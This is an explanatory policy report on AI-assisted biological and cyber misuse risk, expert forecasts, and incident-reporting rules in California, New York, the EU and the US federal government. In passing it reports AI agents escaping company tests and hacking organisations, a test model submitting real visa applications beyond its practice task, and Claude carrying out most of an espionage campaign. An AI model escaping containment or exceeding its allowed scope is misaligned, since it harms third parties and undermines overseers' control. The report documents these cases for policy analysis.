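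Rules elsewhere are mostly weaker or unfinished. Mehta and Hopkins report that the European Union is considering mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers have joined an industry group that screens orders. Outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026).

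The new US policy also creates a channel for reporting near misses. Approved screening systems will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI before anyone is harmed. Most flagged orders will probably be innocent, but investigators could learn of a failed attempt even if the developer of the customer's AI model never noticed it.

### What experts predicted in 2025

The best-known forecast comes from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the yearly chance, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the VCT, a test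 of virology troubleshooting.

The institute also asked about a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. The median forecast was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

These answers can be used in the expression for expected harm. For events this rare, the yearly probability already accounts for the number of attempts and their chance of success, so multiplying it by a death toll gives expected deaths per year. The survey gives only a minimum death toll of 100,000, so the last column of the table uses Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for comparison.

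| Scenario in the survey | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year at 100,000 per epidemic | Expected deaths a year at 2.5 million per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 |
| AI matches a top team on the VCT | 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 |

The assumed death toll changes every result by a factor of 25, while advanced AI changes it by a factor of about four or five. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people will die. Comparisons within a column are more useful because the uncertain death toll affects every row equally. They suggest that the experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, and that even a probability well below 2% can justify considerable spending.

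Small differences between the rows mean little. For example, the experts gave a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a written test than if AI had already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, even though the second would be far more alarming. They may have taken success on the test as a sign that AI was also improving quickly in other ways, or the question may be too difficult for people to answer consistently.

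Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional answer were reliable, their estimate of the risk should have risen towards 1.5%. In a later survey of 77 experts and forecasters, described by Parry and colleagues, the median was again 0.3%. The second group evidently did not think o3's test result had made the danger five times greater, although the two surveys asked different people and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

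After the forecasters learned that Active Site's trial had found no significant uplift, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers asked about a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. That is little more than double the original 0.3%, although success in the laboratory was five times as likely with AI. One reading is that the forecasters expected only about a third of the risk to come from people like the trial's novices, so more success among novices would leave the rest of the risk unchanged. The survey's definition of "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, which a chatbot for novices would hardly affect.

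A median can also hide wide disagreement. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers, but agreement after discussion doesn't prove the group was right.

A decade without an attack would not show who was right, because the chance of such a decade is about 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and still 86% if it is 1.5%. There is also reason to suspect that the experts lean towards concern, since the institute recruited some of them from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. This is less worrying because the generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Righetti's separate model gives figures of the same order, but it is not an independent check because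 he also worked on the survey. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey in full.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

AI companies began to add biological safeguards before anyone had shown that their models could help an amateur make a weapon. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a dangerous level of capability, or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model needed these protections but applied them anyway. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections, known as ASL-3, as measures to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of their weights.

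OpenAI made a similar choice that year when it treated ChatGPT Agent, and later the reasoning version of GPT-5, as "High" in biological capability, a label for models that could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach" because it lacked "definitive evidence." Google DeepMind also added protections to a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, after an early warning in its own tests.

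OpenAI and Anthropic now treat some of their models as able to help with known weapons, though neither company has laboratory proof that they can.

The case for acting early is that leaving out a necessary filter could lead to an epidemic, while an unnecessary filter would slow some scientists and drive away some customers, and the company could remove it later. Waiting for proof is also impractical, because companies release models faster than researchers can run laboratory trials. Survey respondents estimated that the package of safeguards would reduce the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

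One company's filters can't provide all of that benefit, because the package also included mandatory DNA screening and private weights for frontier models. Neither condition fully holds in late 2026, and if Claude or ChatGPT refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try an open-weight model. The filters on closed models still matter if those models are substantially better, or if some attackers don't know how to run an open-weight one.

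### The case that companies overstate the risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* calls for a sound theory and a robust test, and "we could not rule it out" falls far short of that standard. No affordable experiment can exclude a small increase in a small risk, so a company could apply the same reasoning to almost any capable model. The paper's contributors include staff of Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules, while some of the people who warn of the danger are paid to test for it.

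Critics can also point out that the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from models, that the forecasters who saw its results lowered their estimates on balance, and that there is no publicly known case of a mass-casualty biological attack that used AI. A warning that a model might be dangerously capable is also advertising for the model. Restrictions, on the other hand, are certain to do some harm. Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and treatments, so filters block some legitimate research.

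These are good reasons to distrust precise figures and demand better experiments, but weaker reasons to do nothing in the meantime, because neither one trial of older models nor years without an attack can rule out a serious increase in risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, but argues that policymakers should also use modelling, historical experience and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. If governments waited for actual harm, they could not act on this risk until after an epidemic.

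Some precautions don't require settling the argument about AI. Bengio and colleagues list better detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and broadly effective antiviral drugs, which would also help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents. Deciding whether to release a model's weights is harder, because a company can't reverse the release.

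## How California, New York and Illinois define a reportable catastrophe

In September 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first US law that requires frontier developers to report dangerous events to the state. Singer and colleagues note that it has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss. For misuse, however, the law's other conditions often matter more than either number.

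### Where 50 people and $1 billion came from

The thresholds originated in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. Its definition of "critical harm" included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not set a number for "mass casualties."

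Besides requiring reports, SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the part of his veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He did not discuss in that passage whether $500 million was the right sum.

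Newsom then convened a group of experts to write a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended a system for reporting incidents but didn't propose a number of deaths or amount of damage that would trigger a report. In July 2025, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. This draft set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A bill that New York's legislature had passed in June also used 100 people and $1 billion. Both bills referred to damage to "rights in money or property," so California may well have borrowed the figures from New York.

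By September the threshold had fallen from 100 victims to 50, and the reason is hard to find. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The list does not mention the lower threshold, which widened the bill. Neither analysis justifies the figures in its summary of the bill, and neither do the 16 legislative findings that open the enacted law.

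| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Cyberattacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties," with no number | At least $500 million | The model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for doing so |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | The model carries out an attack or assists in one |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | The model carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight |

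Without a stated reason for the thresholds, outsiders can only check whether the figures are consistent with each other. A threshold of 100 people or $1 billion treats one victim as equivalent to $10 million. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh the costs of a regulation. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the comparison is loose anyway because the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A threshold of 50 people or $1 billion implies $20 million per victim.

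The choice between thresholds of 100 and 50 makes little difference in a growing epidemic. If the number of people killed or seriously ill doubled every five days, the outbreak would pass 50 only five days before it passed 100. The choice matters more for an attack with a fixed number of victims, such as a chemical release that seriously injured 70 people.

A better criticism is that the thresholds suit a ban more than a reporting rule. Lawmakers have reason to reserve a ban for extreme dangers because it is so burdensome, but filing a short form takes a company little work, which could justify a far lower threshold. SB 53 dropped the ban but kept figures of a similar size. Developers can reply that a low threshold would bring the state too many trivial reports. SB 1047 addressed this problem by defining incidents separately from critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report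 an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of a model's weights or a serious failure of its controls, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would therefore have covered near misses that SB 53 leaves out.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 sets its casualty threshold at "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people," according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Summaries of the law, including the committee's own September synopsis, often shorten this to 50 deaths, but an attack that killed nobody and seriously injured 51 people would also meet the threshold. The law does not define a serious injury.

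Reaching that scale is not sufficient. The risk must be "foreseeable and material," the developer's activities with the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the harm must arise from "a single incident." The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
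- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law does not define "materially contribute." Real and substantial help is probably enough, since the ordinary meaning of "contribute" does not require the model to have been necessary for the attack. If the law did require that, a developer could almost always deny that its model had materially contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that groups of trained chemists have a 40% chance of completing a weapon unaided and a 50% chance with a model. If the model never causes a group to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, four in five of the groups that succeed with it would have succeeded anyway, and nobody could tell which. An experiment can measure the model's average effect over many people,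 but a developer deciding whether to report has only one case.

The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," but legislators removed the last two terms, leaving only "single incident." The change matters most for hacking. If an attacker used a model to steal $100,000 from each of 20,000 companies, the losses would total $2 billion. The July wording would easily have covered this campaign. Under the enacted wording, a developer could argue that there were 20,000 incidents, each far below $1 billion. A program that spreads by itself after a single release would be easier to treat as one incident.

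Even if a person plans and directs the whole attack, it counts under the weapons clause if the model gave "expert-level assistance." Models now outscore virologists on written tests of laboratory problems, so some of their advice would probably meet this standard. But a novice may benefit most from basic help, such as an explanation of what a paper means or which source to trust. A developer could argue that this help was not expert-level because an expert would not need it, even if the novice would have failed without it. The clause also leaves out conventional weapons, so advice on building an ordinary bomb would not count, however many people the bomb killed.

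The law treats cyberattacks very differently from weapons. The July draft would have covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack." The enacted law requires the model to engage in the attack itself, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." If a criminal has a model write malicious code and then runs the attack by hand, the attack appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

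Attacks that a model mostly runs are harder to classify. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, Claude did most of the work, but people made four to six important decisions in each operation. A lawyer could argue that approving a break-in counts as meaningful oversight.

The law also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. It refers only to "human" oversight, which would naturally include the attacker's. On that reading, a theft might qualify if the thief left the model running unattended, but not if the thief supervised it, even though the victims' losses and the model's abilities could be the same. If only the developer's oversight counted, many more attacks would qualify, because developers rarely watch a customer's session as it happens.

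### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes risks from information a model gives out if that information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form." The September analysis lists this exclusion among the exemptions legislators added after July.

The scope of the exclusion depends on what "form" means. The exclusion clearly covers a model that copies a paragraph from a published paper. But a model that combines facts from thirty papers, leaves out the mistakes and answers follow-up questions provides something that no single source does, although each fact is public. A developer could argue that the information is still substantially similar, and the state could answer that the help came from the selection and explanation.

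The public source must be "a source other than a foundation model," so a developer can't excuse its model's advice by showing that a rival's open-weight model would have given the same answer. This test is stricter for each developer than one that compares its model with the tools attackers already have.

The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This gives developers some protection when an attacker connects a model to ordinary hacking tools that carry out most of the attack. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government as well.

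Only some financial losses count toward SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Property can be "tangible or intangible," so stolen cryptocurrency would probably qualify, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. The July draft's reference to "rights in money or property" was arguably broader than the final "damage to, or loss of, property." After a large cyberattack, much of the cost may be lost sales and wages for staff who can't work. SB 53 doesn't settle whether those costs are property losses, so the same attack could be above or below $1 billion depending on how accountants classify them.

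### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report critical safety incidents, but they do not have to report an incident merely because a catastrophic risk exists. Legislators substantially narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident between July and September 2025.

| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
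| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable, with thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion | Reportable, with thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Reportable only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

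Most misuse can be reportable only as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." The other categories of incident don't apply when a customer asks a model for help with an attack and gets it. Nobody has stolen the weights, and the model has not deceived its developer. Nobody has lost control of the model either, because it did what its user wanted.

The theft provision covers some misuse indirectly, but inconsistently. A developer probably has to report an attack that injures one person if the attacker used stolen model weights. If a paying customer carries out the same attack through the developer's own website, the developer has no duty to report it unless it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. Yet the developer could investigate the customer's attack much more easily, because it may have a record of the conversation.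 Attacks using open-weight models resemble the customer's case, since anyone who downloads published weights has permission to do so.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, so the natural reading is that the risk materialises only when the harm reaches that size. Someone could argue instead that the risk begins to materialise when an attacker releases a weapon, and that the first death is already "harm resulting from" it. Officials would get an earlier warning under that reading, but a company's lawyers could reasonably reject it, because one casualty doesn't obviously mean that a risk of more than 50 has materialised. On either reading, a failed attack that harms nobody isn't reportable misuse.

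SB 53 lets some employees raise the alarm before anyone is injured. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the state Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not punish them for it. But reporting is voluntary, and the final law dropped the July draft's protection for contractors.

The law's annual review may not fix these gaps. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it has no similar duty to review the definitions of a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

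### What a California developer has to report, and when

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it, though the committee's September synopsis counts the 15 days from the incident itself. Under the law, if an attack happened in January and the developer first connected it to its model on July 1, the report would be due on July 16. The law doesn't specify how certain a developer must be before it has discovered an incident, so a company that investigates slowly could delay its own deadline.

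If the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury," the deadline is 24 hours. The law requires the developer to tell whichever authority is appropriate, which may be a police force or a public safety agency. Some summaries wrongly imply that this urgent report also goes to Cal OES.

The 24-hour rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents, which limits its use as an early warning. A developer that sees a customer preparing a biological attack has no duty under this rule to call the police, because the customer has not yet harmed anyone. The rule would apply if an attack had already seriously injured 60 people and threatened more. Developers can still warn the police voluntarily, and other laws may require them to.

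The form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers can amend a report when they learn more. Members of the public can also file confidential reports through Cal OES's online portal, according to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a hospital or security company that traced an attack to a model before the developer did would have no guarantee that anyone would read its report.

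Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank, and it limits access to details that could help someone repeat an attack. But it also means other developers may not learn about a weakness in time to fix their own models.

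Cal OES must produce an anonymised report every year from January 1, 2027, but it will be difficult to make the report useful. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers might identify a developer from very few details. There will also be few incidents to combine if the thresholds exclude nearly all of them.

California receives some information even when nothing has gone wrong. Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies "another reasonable schedule." The July draft would have required developers to publish these assessments. Officials could learn from the summaries about a model that tries to get around its controls inside the company, but they are much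 less likely to learn about customers, because the summaries concern internal use.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. The fine is probably less of a deterrent than the embarrassment of having concealed an attack that killed dozens of people.

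Cal OES may also let developers comply by following a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's and aims to reduce the same risks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

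| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Event to report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Scale of a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss | The same |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after discovery, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
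| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's "reasonable belief" standard may matter more than its shorter deadline. Suppose that on a Monday investigators tell a developer that its model ran an attack on a group of hospitals that left 60 patients dead or seriously injured. On Tuesday the developer finds matching activity in its logs, and three weeks later a forensic team confirms the link. In New York the report would be due that Friday, because the logs support a reasonable belief. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the forensic team confirmed the link, which would make the report due about five weeks after it found the matching activity.

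A reasonable-belief standard will produce some false alarms. People suspected a cyberattack during the technology outages of November 2026 but found no evidence of one. For an emergency service, an early report that the developer later withdraws as mistaken is usually better than an accurate one that arrives after a month.

New York narrowed its reporting requirement to bring its law into line with California's. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report certain events, including unauthorised use of a model and serious failures of its controls, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer might have had to report a foiled attack under that wording. The amended act requires faster reporting than California's law once an incident qualifies, but it has the same difficulty covering misuse that stops short of a catastrophe.

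Illinois has also adopted a framework that resembles SB 53, but states with similar frameworks can set different deadlines, as New York did. A developer whose model causes harm in several states therefore can't assume that a report filed on California's schedule will meet the other states' deadlines.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

A year after SB 53 passed, Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, after the disclosure that AI agents had broken out of company tests and hacked other organisations. The order directed the state's Government Operations Agency to work with outside experts to examine ways to strengthen the law, including widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents," among them those that large developers had recently reported.

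The order's preamble also mentions "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons," but its instruction about incident reports concerns only loss of control. A wider definition of loss of control would cover an agent that breaks out of a test without injuring anyone, but would not by itself require a developer to report a customer who tried and failed to build a weapon.

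The agency's recommendations, published on November 18, include broader incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing and letting the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency also proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to a CalMatters story carried by Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

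A 48-hour deadline would be shorter than New York's, but it would help little with misuse unless legislators also changed which events qualify, because a deadline applies only to events that must be reported. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thought the incident-reporting proposals were very close to what he would have recommended. He added that "a lot depends on leg-text-level details," meaning the exact wording of a future bill. His comments appear in *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions chosen by the Governor of California's office, so it is a poor guide to what critics think.

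The recommendations have no legal force, and SB 53's definitions and deadlines still apply. In the same collection, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to work with the legislature from January to put "full incident reporting" into law, but does not define the phrase. Legislators introduced the first related bills on December 7. One of them, AB 1, would assign independent evaluators to large developers and let Cal OES order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

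Congress could preempt these plans. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the bill yet.

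## What the European Union and the US federal government want reported

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report an incident if it leads to a single death, while California and New York set a far higher threshold for most misuse. The US federal government has no comparable law, but since October 2026 it has demanded that AI companies disclose incidents and has published voluntary guidance. An older law separately requires victims of cyberattacks to report them.

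### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident in Article 3(49). It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
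- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't specify a number of victims or a sum of money. Unlike parts of California's definition, it doesn't require the model to have given expert-level help or to have acted without human oversight.

The word "indirectly" greatly widens the rule. In 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on a parallel reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices. In one of its examples, a system misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The harm counts even though the doctor made the decision. By the same logic, a death could count if a criminal used a model to write ransomware that shut down a hospital's records, and a patient died because treatment was delayed.

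Long chains of causes are hard to prove. In September 2020 a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf University Hospital, in which AI had no known part, forced an ambulance to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors investigated but concluded they could not show that the delay had caused her death. A developer would face the same difficulty and would also have to work out what its model contributed.

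The definition doesn't mention deliberate misuse, but it is better read as including it. The Act lists "incident" alongside "malfunctioning", which suggests that an incident can happen when the system works as designed. If only malfunctions counted, the rule wouldn't cover a model that helped someone commit murder without malfunctioning.

Some attacks without casualties should also qualify. Stealing patients' medical records, for example, may involve a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A developer could reply that the hospital had the duty to protect the records and that the model's role in the theft breached no obligation. The test for infrastructure is stricter, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. An attack on a water company might not qualify if the company restored its systems from backups after three days, even if the disruption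 was serious.

### Who has to report, and how fast

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act covers more models. The duty applies to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU and has no exemption for open-weight models.

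"Without undue delay" is vague, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets exact deadlines. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Type of harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
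| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code requires a report even if the developer only suspects the connection with reasonable likelihood. Suppose a developer learns on a Monday that its model probably helped an attacker destroy the control equipment of a regional power grid, and that one person died in the blackout. The report on the grid would be due that Wednesday, and the report on the death would be due on Thursday of the following week.

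Allowing more time to report a death than a power grid failure makes sense because a grid failure can keep hurting people while officials wait for the report, whereas a report about a death often helps only with later investigation. This ordering works less well for a biological attack, in which the first death may be the earliest sign of an epidemic and ten days is a long time to wait for a report.

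The two-day and ten-day reports can be incomplete. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the developer has done about it. The developer must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs people gave the model and any way they got round its safeguards. People usually get round safeguards deliberately, so this requirement supports the view that deliberate misuse counts.

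Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't list cybersecurity breaches as a separate kind of harm, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms listed there. Signatories have agreed to treat serious breaches as reportable anyway.

Near misses are not reportable on their own. The Code asks developers to include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident. That data could help investigators find a pattern, but only after someone has been harmed. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face. GovAI also notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

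### Cyber offence and biological weapons as systemic risks

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyber offence, it covers models that make attacks possible for more people as well as models that help already capable attackers do more damage.

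A signatory must decide in advance what level of each risk it considers acceptable. It must then test the model, estimate the risk, add safeguards and send the AI Office a report explaining why releasing the model is acceptable. These duties apply before anyone has been harmed, so a developer whose model could give serious help with a biological weapon has to explain its precautions even if nobody has tried to misuse the model.

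California uses its definition of catastrophic risk both for planning and for deciding which misuse to report. The EU bases planning on systemic risks but reporting on serious incidents, which do not have to be catastrophic. A single death from an AI-assisted attack is reportable even though it falls far short of a systemic risk. A drawback of this separation is that if a customer spends months seeking help with a biological weapon and gives up, no serious incident has occurred, even though the developer has seen a systemic risk firsthand.

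Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI, which SpaceX later acquired, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still report serious incidents and show by other means that it complies with the Act, but the Code's deadlines do not bind it.

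### What the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

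The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. California's maximum is a flat $1 million per violation. A signatory that reported on day six instead of day five wouldn't automatically be fined, because the fine is for breaking the Act, but the Commission could treat the missed deadline as evidence of undue delay.

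### The September executive order and accord

US federal policy moved quickly in the autumn of 2026, but mostly through statements and voluntary promises. On September 29, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made "super intelligence", or SI, the government's term for AI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order also gave his science adviser until November 28 to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Officials began making demands of "SI companies" before then, so it was not clear which companies they meant.

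At the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding", which has no legal meaning. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's Code but not the accord. Meta had rejected the Code before signing the accord.

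The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company should have a team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

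None of the five commitments requires companies to report incidents by a certain time. An auditor might still uncover an incident that a company had missed or chosen not to disclose, but under the accord the government would depend on the auditor or the company to report it.

### The visa applications and the demand for disclosure

The federal demand for incident reports followed a mistake by one of Anthropic's test models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems.

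Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 and published a report on several such incidents the next day. By then Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure by telling AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

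*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force described disclosure as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Its leaders later warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification," but the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Calling disclosure an obligation doesn't create a legal duty for private companies, and Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report AI incidents.

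President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about military supplies, to require developers to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The order concerned plans and test results more than incidents, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

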